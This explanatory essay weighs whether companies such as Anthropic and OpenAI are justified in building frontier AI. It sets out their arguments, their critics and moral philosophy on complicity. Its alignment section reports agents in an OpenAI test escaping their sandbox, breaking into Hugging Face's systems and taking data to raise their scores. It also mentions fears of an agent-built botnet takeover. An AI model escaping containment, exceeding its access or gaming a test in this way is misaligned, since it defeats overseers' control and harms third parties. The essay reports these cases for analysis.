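# Whether building frontier AI can be ethically justified, and what its leaders are responsible for

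## What frontier AI is and who decides about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. A handful of companies do that work, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta, SpaceXAI (xAI until July 2026) and several Chinese firms are level with them or behind. The companies' leaders expect great benefits from the technology, and several of them also warn that it could end in disaster. Anthropic has warned that its AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Answering the moral questions of whether a company can be right to build something it describes that way, and what its leaders are responsible for, takes some knowledge of the technology and of who controls it.

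### The technology

Most frontier systems are large language models. Engineers train them on very large amounts of text and then on many kinds of tasks, so that they can write, program, answer questions and operate a computer. An AI agent is such a model using tools like a web browser to do a job of many steps with little supervision.

The label "frontier" applies to different models over time. ChatGPT belonged to the frontier when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now calls that version a "bumbling preview", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Much of the change is recent. Altman recalled in early December that, at the start of 2026, people used models for some coding but didn't commonly build entire applications with them, and few expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics. AI now does both of these things.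 In the same remarks, which appear in Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), Altman said he expects progress to speed up again in 2027.

Few companies can afford to build frontier AI. The spending is driven by scaling laws, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the first to document. Amodei (2026) writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI systems get predictably better at almost every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. So a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying computing power. Anthropic had committed nearly $900 billion to it when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

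Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Company leaders often use related terms, and their definitions vary. OpenAI and Google DeepMind speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people in every area. Amodei prefers "powerful AI" and defines it more exactly than most. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and it could do anything a person can do through a computer and work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, separately or together, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei also requires it to exceed the most capable humans at these tasks, so in practice it differs little from superintelligence. He wrote in January 2026 that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

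It helps to know which level of AI a speaker has in mind, because the largest hopes and the gravest fears both concern future systems, and the usefulness or unreliability of today's chatbots does little to settle either. Present systems have drawn their own complaints, including lawsuits against OpenAI that allege psychological manipulation and wrongful death, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*.

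Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. An incident in July 2026 is a fair example of alignment failing. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills inside a sandbox, a computer environment meant to have no way out. According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, which draws on reporting by Time, the agents found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software, used it to move through OpenAI's systems and reached the open internet. They then inferred that the AI company Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, broke into its systems and took information that helped them score higher. OpenAI's staff had not meant to leave that route open. Amodei said that smaller incidents of this sort had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

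Success at alignment would still leave other dangers. A system that does what its user intends will also help a user who intends to make a virus, unless its developers train it to refuse. OpenAI argued in an essay of late November 2026 that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. So a company's reported progress on alignment is not enough to show that its systems are safe.

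Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building more capable AI, has begun. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that models increasingly help to develop their successors and that this is driving the recent leap in what Google's models can do. Mathur (2026) adds in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Google intends to keep human oversight of the process, out of concern about losing control. In September, Amodei gave a similar explanation for the whole industry's acceleration and warned that the process could outpace people's ability to understand the systems. He proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up.

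### The companies

The main Western companies, as of December 2026, are these:

| Company | Who leads it | Kind of body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Public benefit corporation, listed on Nasdaq since November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president, who reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet | Subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's listed parent company |
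| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive; Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Conventional listed company with a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX | Part of SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026 |

Older articles often won't match this table. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and was its public face for years, stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations without the chief executive's title, so Pichai now has to be counted among the people in charge of Google's AI. xAI merged with SpaceX early in the year and changed its name five months later, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). Meta's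 division is also recent. It grew out of a single phone call, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), and Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be very bad for the company financially.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit business that must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders and report annually on the benefit it provides. But the board itself decides how to weigh those interests and which benefits and harms to report, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability points out in Mint.

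Being a public benefit corporation does change what a company's directors are free to do. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that the directors had a legal duty to sell, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered things besides the price. So the form lets a board give up profit for its mission, but hardly forces it to. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, says in the same article that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

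A company's legal form is also a poor guide to how dangerous its work is. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, left in August to co-found a public benefit corporation. Nolan reports that it aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Automating machine learning research is recursive self-improvement, so that is part of the company's business plan.

An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. But much of the decision about how fast to go still rests with each company. OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It gives the example of September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, at what it calls a real competitive cost.

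### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about whether all this is justified usually mix up three questions:

1. Should anyone build frontier AI, at the present pace or at all?
2. May a given company build it while others do?
3. Has a given leader acted well?

Whether anyone should build frontier AI depends on what companies and governments ought to do jointly, and if the answer is no, the obvious remedy is a law or an agreement between states. Whether Anthropic may build it is a narrower question, because anyone answering it has to take the conduct of OpenAI, Google and other developers as given. Whether Amodei has acted well depends on what he knew, what he had the power to change and how he used that power.

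The answers can differ, as Amodei's did in September 2026. A former Anthropic researcher had publicly warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build technologies that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with the researcher more than he disagreed, and he wrote that building AI too fast is reckless. He thought the industry as a whole should not go on at this speed, but he described Anthropic as a "most responsible player" and did not suggest that it should leave the field. Someone could accept both answers and still think badly of Amodei, for instance if they found that he could have slowed Anthropic's work and chose not to. Someone else might think that nobody should have founded Anthropic, yet give Amodei credit for urging the companies to let outside evaluators in.

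In the same exchange, as Hindustan Times reports it, the researcher's warning was about two named companies. Amodei replied that the researcher was calling out the dynamic of the whole industry, not Anthropic, which turned a charge against a company into a remark about the whole industry. Critics make the opposite mistake when they argue that because the technology is dangerous, each person who works on it is guilty.

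### Justified, excused, permitted, required

Justifying an act means showing that it was right, or at least permitted. Excusing it means accepting that it was wrong but showing that the person who did it is less to blame. A driver who speeds to get a bleeding passenger to hospital has a justification, while one who speeds because the speedometer has just failed has an excuse.

Company leaders offer both justifications and excuses, often together. "The outcome is safer with us at the frontier" is a justification, and if it is true the company has nothing to apologise for. "Competition leaves us no room to slow down" is more naturally an excuse. A leader who says this concedes that going slower would be better, so the excuse holds only while the pressure lasts, and the company may still owe something to the people it has put at risk. The no-difference argument, that an act is not wrong because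 someone else would have done it anyway, is harder to classify. It is usually offered as a justification, but someone who rejects it as a justification might still accept it as an excuse.

"Justified" can also mean either permitted (not wrong to do) or required (wrong not to do). If building frontier AI is only permitted, a company could stop without wronging anyone. Some companies' statements suggest a duty to build, which needs much stronger evidence than a permission does. OpenAI's November essay, as The Free Press Journal summarises it, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and Amodei has said that not developing the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits. OpenAI does attach a condition, concluding in the same essay that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

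It may be acceptable for a company to do something while it is legal, and still right for lawmakers to prohibit every company from doing it.

### Three moral outlooks

Much of the disagreement about frontier AI comes from people who agree on the facts and start from different moral outlooks.

One common approach is to judge the decision to build frontier AI by its consequences. People who take this approach compare what is likely to happen if a company builds with the counterfactual, meaning what would happen if it acted otherwise, and weight each outcome by its probability. On this view, a company is right to build something dangerous if not building it would leave the world in more danger.

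Others start from rights. They hold that each person has claims that other people's gains do not simply outweigh, including a claim against strangers who would gamble with that person's life. Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. On this view, a company can have wronged the public even if everything turns out well. But every car journey also puts strangers at some risk, so a defender of rights has to say which risks people may impose on each other without asking.

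Judging by character means considering what conduct reveals about a person, such as honesty, courage, greed or self-deception. This approach suits leaders better than whole industries. Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10 percent of Anthropic, a holding worth nearly $150 billion at the price of the share sale, according to The Korea Times. They have committed to give away 80 percent of their wealth. People who judge by consequences will treat the holding as a pressure on future decisions, while those who judge by character will want to know whether someone with that much at stake can weigh the danger honestly, and whether the pledge is a reason to think so.

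How to judge OpenAI's pause in September depends on the ethical starting point. Judged by its consequences, the pause was good if the safety work removed more danger than OpenAI's rivals added by catching up. In terms of rights, the pause gave the people exposed to the risk no more say than they had before, even if it lowered that risk. Accepting a real loss for the sake of caution reflects well on the character of the people who decided on it, though the account of that loss is OpenAI's own.

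### The order of the judgement

Anyone judging frontier AI companies should begin with the strongest version of their case for building the technology, then test its premises one at a time: that someone else would build it anyway, that nobody can stop the race, and that the benefits are worth the chance of catastrophe. Consent comes next, because even very favourable odds don't show that the people exposed have agreed to the risk. The third step is to compare the companies' actions with their promises. Individuals come after that, because a fair verdict on a leader depends on what the company was entitled to do and what it did. This step covers how far particular leaders changed the course of events, how to divide responsibility among everyone involved, and whether a person should take or keep a job at a frontier company. News coverage comes last, because a reader who has worked through the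 other steps is better able to notice what a story has left out.

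## Setting out the companies' case for building

The leaders of frontier companies have been arguing for their work since 2015, in founding statements, charters and personal essays. The argument's structure has stayed roughly the same, but some of its premises have changed, and the leaders don't all rely on the same ones. The fullest version is in two essays that Amodei published in the autumn of 2026.

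### OpenAI's reasoning from 2015 to 2023

When Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI in December 2015, they argued that human-level AI could do enormous good, or enormous damage if people built or used it badly, and that nobody could tell when it would arrive. When it did, they said, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. OpenAI (2015) gave its nonprofit status as the reason to expect it would do this, since researchers with no duty to earn a return could concentrate on doing good.

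The wording of that statement has changed since it was published, which matters for anyone quoting it. The text reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) says the founders want AI spread as widely "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the phrase now ends at "as possible". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the company also dropped safety from its mission statement in 2024, when it cut the statement to a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity.

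OpenAI also claimed in its 2018 Charter that it would have to be at the cutting edge itself to have any effect on how AGI turned out, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. This claim turns worry about a technology into a reason to build it. The same reasoning fits OpenAI's promise in the Charter to stop competing and start helping if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

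The promise to stop competing makes sense for a company that builds only to make sure someone careful is in the lead, because it has no reason to keep competing once someone careful is leading. OpenAI's April 2026 principles leave the promise out, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Without it, OpenAI also has to explain why the world needs OpenAI in particular.

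In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that the benefits are so large that stopping development forever is neither possible nor desirable. Someone can accept that claim and still support a five-year pause. OpenAI also said it would act as if the risks were existential, and expected that developers would need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. It argued for building in the meantime because releasing a series of gradually stronger systems lets society adjust while mistakes still do little harm, and because its best safety research had come from working with its most capable models.

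### Altman and Hassabis in 2025 and 2026

On OpenAI's tenth anniversary, Altman called superintelligence almost certain within a decade and defended the policy of releasing models early, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman on OpenAI a decade after its launch*. The following April he made a more political argument, that power over superintelligence will end up either with a few companies or with people at large, and that OpenAI wants the latter. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that he left out another possibility, a market of many competing providers. His framing lets OpenAI remain a central supplier while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. Altman and Brockman later addressed that possibility, at least in writing, in OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, where they favour competition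 in which many companies can succeed over a race with one winner.

Altman's posts of September 2026, which The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* summarises, name two ways AI could end in catastrophe. People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else. Fear of concentrated power gives OpenAI a reason to build even if it is no safer than its rivals, because its presence keeps any of them from leading alone. But adding builders also intensifies the race, which makes losing control more likely. Altman proposes a "narrow middle path" on which safety techniques stay ahead of capabilities, and he wrote that nobody at a frontier lab should come to work if the lab can't deliver that.

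Hassabis is on record here mainly for supporting Amodei's call to slow down, as Altman and Musk also did, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Endorsing a slower pace doesn't commit Google to Anthropic's reasons for building frontier AI, so anyone judging the companies' case shouldn't credit Google with those reasons.

### Amodei's version

Dubach's *Two Anthropics* divides Anthropic's founding case into two claims: that labs have to be at the frontier, and that competing on safety would lead rivals to improve their own. He says the case depends on the second claim, and Amodei's recent essays support his view.

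Amodei describes his path into AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, expecting it to become the best way to speed up medical research. He soon came to think that the risks were serious too, and wondered whether to work in the field at all. Part of his answer was that the probability of disaster depends on what the builders and the governments above them choose to do, though people talk about building AI as if that probability were fixed.

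Amodei argues that whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI can help defend against AI that others have built badly, and concludes that with the right choices the risks can become very small.

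Most of this is hard to dispute, but the reasons don't fully support the conclusion. They show that careful building is less dangerous than careless building, but not how dangerous it is. Someone could accept every step and still put the risk from the most careful possible project at 20 percent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei described Anthropic's course as a middle way between building too fast and not building at all. He thinks not building could leave AI to authoritarian powers. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety.

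Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that a careful leading company leads its rivals to adopt safer practices. He describes several ways this can happen in Part 2. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. The most concrete way is through recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

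He then admits that a race to the top works better when the careful company is in the lead, because a leader has more influence on the others, but that a leader also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the effect is weaker, but still present, when the careful company is not in the lead. He also pledges that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

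### The case as premises

Put together from these texts, the case runs as follows:

1. The benefits of frontier AI are very large.
2. If one company stops building it, others will build it anyway, nearly as soon.
3. Some of those others would build it less carefully.
4. A careful builder at the frontier lowers the total risk, even counting the risk that it adds.
5. Stopping everyone is infeasible, or undesirable, or both.

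Therefore a careful company is permitted, and perhaps required, to build.

Anthropic and OpenAI support these premises to different degrees:

| Premise | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large benefits | Asserts it: cures for most major diseases, possibly within 5–10 years | Asserts it: abundance, faster scientific discovery |
| Others will build anyway | Asserts it outright (January 2026) | Mostly assumes it, from 2015 onwards |
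| Some would do it worse | Asserts it, above all about authoritarian states | Suggests it: says it can't tell whether other labs meet comparable standards |
| A careful builder lowers total risk | Asserts it, as the race to the top | Asserted a need to be at the cutting edge (2018); now stresses shared standards and spreading power |
| Stopping is infeasible or undesirable | Asserts both, for a stop or a pause | Asserted both of stopping forever (2023); would forgo superintelligence rather than lose control (2026) |
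| Conclusion | Permitted, with hints of a duty | "Imperative" to keep building smarter AI |

The benefits carry less weight than their place at the start of every essay suggests, because they are a reason for somebody to build frontier AI, not necessarily for any particular company to do so. If others would build it nearly as soon, the cures would arrive nearly as soon without Anthropic. So a company that disclaims most of the danger on the ground that someone else would have caused it can't also claim all of the benefit.

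The narrower question of whether a given company may build depends mainly on whether a careful builder lowers total risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe would be 10 percent if Anthropic didn't exist. Its research and example subtract 3 points, and the risk of accidents with its own systems adds 1. If its presence at the frontier speeds up the field enough to add 1 more, the total is 9 percent, and Anthropic has made the world safer. If the speedup adds 3, the total is 11 percent, and Anthropic has made the world more dangerous even if it is more careful than all its rivals. Amodei therefore has to show that Anthropic's research and influence on other companies reduce risk by more than its own accidents and the faster pace increase it. He thinks its track record shows this, a claim to be examined in the comparison of the companies' conduct with their promises.

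Whether anyone should build frontier AI depends partly on whether stopping is feasible and desirable. Someone who thinks it is both could still allow a careful company to build until governments impose a halt, provided the company supports the halt in the meantime.

The argument also assumes that the company making it is a careful builder, though this premise is rarely stated separately. Any developer could assert the other five premises. In 2015 OpenAI offered as evidence of its good character that it had no investors to satisfy, which no company at the frontier can say now.

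### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause had made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

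In January 2026 Amodei raised a different objection. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or "even substantially slowing" the technology fundamentally untenable. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and that there was too much money to be made. If one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast, and if democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible, in which chip export controls would set autocracies back by a few years and democracies would use that lead to build more carefully. For the time being he wanted limited rules, and stronger ones if evidence of concrete danger appeared.

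By June Amodei thought some of that evidence had appeared, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he therefore asked for binding regulation modeled on aviation's, with compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block the release of those that failed. He added that AI might come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, perhaps soon, but that lawmakers should not act on that possibility prematurely.

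Three months later Amodei wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He argued that recursive self-improvement had accelerated progress since about the summer. After the Hugging Face break-in, he also feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. In November he turned these proposals into principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

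Amodei may have changed his mind, but his account of why extra time would be useful is coherent. Present models, unlike those of 2023, give researchers plenty to study, and he thinks even one or two extra years of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use the time for, including longer testing and research into what happens inside models.

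But he also writes in September that slowing down would give the public more time to deliberate about how to use AI. That was equally true in 2023, when OpenAI made a similar argument that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt and to regulate. So there was an answer to "what would you do with the extra time?", though perhaps not one that would have helped alignment researchers.

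Amodei's change of position on feasibility is harder to explain. Both of his reasons for slowing down show that the danger has grown, but neither makes slowing down easier. The recipe for building powerful AI was as simple in September as in January, and more money was at stake. His best defense is that the slight moderation he described in January already included export controls and a common legal framework, and that he had said stronger evidence would justify stronger action. Even so, in eight months he went from treating "substantially slowing" as untenable to treating it as necessary. Anyone who relied on his January claim to dismiss a slowdown should notice that he no longer dismisses one.

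"Others will build anyway" is partly a prediction about what a few named people will do, so their reaction to the essay matters. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that after the essay appeared, Musk posted "Dario is right" and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that a few days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called racing ahead at all costs absurd. None of them had agreed to anything binding, but they now said they would rather slow down, after each company had been citing the others' refusal to do so.

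### Mowshowitz's criticism, and what Amodei has answered

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the January essay good in many respects but objected to its treatment of people more worried than Amodei. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur, turns some of these people's positions into straw men, and presents himself as the sensible middle between two extremes when the evidence isn't symmetrical. He also objected to the conclusion. Amodei warned that the technology might kill everyone, then said that others would go ahead regardless and ruled out doing very much about it, which Mowshowitz read as a renewed commitment to racing.

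The complaint about straw men is partly fair. Amodei addresses one serious argument, that training AI on many kinds of goals will teach it to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He replies that this mistakes a neat conceptual argument for proof, and that real models are much messier. He accepts a moderate version, in which unpredictable systems sometimes turn out both coherent and destructive. But calling people's thinking quasi-religious does not answer their arguments, and many who want a halt need only the moderate version to make their case.

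Amodei's later essays do much to answer the complaint that he asked for too little. In January he had come close to ruling out legal limits on speed, but by November he was asking for them. Mowshowitz welcomed parts of this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability.

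Mowshowitz still thinks the case lacks its main argument. Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or why Anthropic would notice if it were false and then stop. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing rivals into both. If Anthropic's idea of the top is still far from safe, as he believes, drawing rivals into both races is a bad trade, especially since Amodei accepts that a company in second place can set an example.

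Finally, he wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The three reasons Amodei gives in November leave this unclear. They are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that building safely is possible. If everyone stopped, the first reason would no longer apply, but the other two would still count against a pause.

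### Attacking a weak version, or accepting a moving one

*Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) describes the race to the top as building the most powerful AI first, so that a safety-conscious lab sets the norms. Amodei rejects that reading in Part 2, where he says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He already believes such a rush would be reckless, so critics would do better to address his admission that leading helps. The advantage of leading gives a careful company much the same incentive to hurry as everyone else.

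Dismissing the September essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale, as some readers did, is another shortcut. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing what technology executives write, uses the sale to make a better argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse and accepts that things need not go on like this, but he objects to letting the company that is winning the race supervise it. In his newsletter of the same day, he notes that Amodei was very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay the share sale. He adds that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. These points count against the assumption that the company is a careful builder and will remain one under pressure, but they do not affect the size of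 the benefits or the likelihood that others would build.

It is a mistake to accept a case whose premises change whenever someone challenges them. For example, a defender of Anthropic might say that it doesn't stop because others would carry on. Asked about everyone stopping together, the defender might point to the benefits. If asked whether the benefits are worth the danger, they might reply that careful companies can build safely, and if asked how anyone knows that, that Anthropic would stop if it turned out to be false. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but a listener can come away thinking that the defender has established all of them, when they have only moved from one to the next. Leaders do deserve credit for changing a premise openly because the evidence has changed. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change.

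The companies' pledges to stop seem to conflict with the premises of their case for building. If others will build anyway, and a careful builder lowers the total risk, then Anthropic should keep going even when the risk is terrible, as long as its presence reduces that risk slightly. Yet Amodei says Anthropic would stop if safe building came to look impossible, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. These pledges are consistent with the premises only if safe building is so hopeless that a careful company can no longer contribute anything useful. In the large range between safe and hopeless, the premises imply that the company should continue, while the pledge seems to require it to stop. A director or legislator could ask each leader what level of risk would trigger the pledge, and who would decide that the company had reached it.

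Asking leaders whether they would support a universal pause is just as useful, because either answer narrows what someone judging the companies' case has to test. A leader who would support a pause that included every developer, including Chinese ones, is relying on the claim that nobody could arrange one, and would have reason to help arrange it. A leader who would refuse even then can't argue that others would build anyway, and is instead claiming that the benefits are worth the risk and that the companies know how to keep the risk small.

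## Testing the claim that someone else would build it

Frontier companies claim that others would build the technology anyway, and that some of them would build it less carefully. These claims lead to different conclusions, though people often treat them as a single defence. A company's work does no harm and no good if its withdrawal would change nothing. But if withdrawing would leave the field to careless builders, the work does some good, and the company's leaders have to show how much.

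The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the no-difference argument in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's notes for ethics students, goes through his cases. In one, a scientist who thinks it would be better if nobody worked on chemical weapons is offered a job in a chemical weapons laboratory, and someone else will take it if the scientist refuses. Glover judges acts by their consequences alone, so he grants that taking the job isn't wrong if refusing really would change nothing. But he thinks people often claim that refusing would change nothing when that isn't true.

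Other writers who consider consequences judge the scientist more harshly. Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, concludes that such research is wrong under both utilitarian theories, which look only at outcomes, and duty-based ones.

### Effects that are easy to miss

One mistake is what Glover calls a size illusion. Someone who gives to famine relief won't end the famine, and may conclude that the gift makes no real difference to anyone, when it may save a life. People can make the same mistake about catastrophic risk. If a company adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of killing all 8 billion people, that amounts, on average, to 8 million deaths, but it can seem negligible if the industry as a whole creates a 20 percent risk.

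Harms can also add up when each one is too small to notice. Glover imagines 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans for lunch. Every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit could say he harmed nobody, although the whole village goes hungry. Glover answers with a principle of divisibility, under which each bandit does a fraction of the total harm, in this case one lunch.

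The pace of AI development is partly like this. No single model release or chip order noticeably shortens the time governments and safety researchers have to prepare, but hundreds of them do, so a company can't count its own share as zero. The principle doesn't resolve the scientist's case, though. If other bandits had been waiting to replace anyone who dropped out, the villagers would have gone just as hungry. Divisibility therefore defeats the claim that a company's contribution is too small to matter, but not the claim that a rival would have made the same contribution.

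The second claim is weaker if a company's conduct changes what its rivals do. Glover describes spirals in which each person's choice affects the next. As a political party declines, for example, each supporter who gives up on it makes voting for it look more pointless to the others, so a vote may matter even if it can't win the election. New AI companies can start a spiral too. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, justified their company with much the same argument that OpenAI's founders had used about six years earlier. Each new company made it more likely that others would build the technology anyway, which gave the next founder more reason to make the same argument.

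Product releases may have the same effect. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Rivals were already experimenting with similar methods, but critics of the industry think those companies invested heavily only because they saw a working product.

Even if someone else is certain to build frontier AI, they may build it later. Anyone who thinks, as Amodei does, that extra time for alignment research is valuable can't also think a year's delay makes no difference. The claim that others will build it anyway is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how soon.

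Glover finds the popular retort "what if everyone did that?" unconvincing, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. If everyone built frontier AI as fast as possible, the result might well be disastrous. But leaders will naturally prefer to say that they build it only on condition of being the most careful builder, and if everyone followed that rule, only one company would build it.

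### What each company does and what they do together

The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two men shooting him at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither man's shot makes any difference to whether he dies. In a 1984 book, Parfit used this case to argue that people must sometimes consider the effects of what they do together, as well as the effects of what each of them does. He later decided that this was a mistake. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) argues that when one person is deciding how to act, other people's behaviour is part of the circumstances. Each person may do the best thing possible in those circumstances while the group does worse than it could have done.

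He distinguishes two ways this can happen. Adapted to two AI companies, one more careful than the other, they look like this:

| | Both build | The careful company stops alone | Both stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the no-difference argument is right | Bad | Equally bad | Best |
| If the careful company is the lesser evil | Second-best | Bad | Best |

Parfit pictures better outcomes as higher ground. If the no-difference argument is right, the companies are in a flat valley, where neither can improve the outcome alone. If the careful company is the lesser evil, they are on a lower peak, and its leaving would make the outcome worse. In both cases, stopping alone achieves nothing, yet the companies together act wrongly because they have a better option. So even if a company proves that it can't improve matters by leaving, it hasn't justified the industry, and it still has other choices,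 such as working for a joint stop.

What a company should do depends on what it has good reason to expect its rivals to do. Parfit thinks that two people who know they both want the best outcome should expect each other to aim for it, and so should aim for it themselves. They could still miss that outcome if a credible joker had told each that the other would do something else. Leaders who tell the public that their rivals will never slow down can have the same effect, even if they are sincere.

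People who start from rights will object to the no-difference argument much earlier. They hold that a person's right not to be killed applies against every potential killer, even if another is waiting. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for his part in the fraud at Enron, came to see his own case this way. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him as saying that if he had refused, the company would have found someone else. He added that this was no more an excuse than it would be for murder.

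Fastow's point is convincing against someone who says only "I was replaceable". It less clearly answers someone who adds "and my replacement would have hurt you more", because the victims might then prefer that the first person take the job.

### Replacing a worker and adding a company

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) works out when that reply succeeds. He imagines an aid worker, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. If she hadn't taken the job, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient, who would have saved nine. Her decision to take the job therefore adds only one to the number of lives saved each week.

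MacAskill applies the same subtraction to harmful jobs, to defend people who take controversial but well-paid work and give much of their pay to charity. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. The company would otherwise have hired someone who cared less about the climate, so her decision probably doesn't increase carbon dioxide emissions and may even reduce them.

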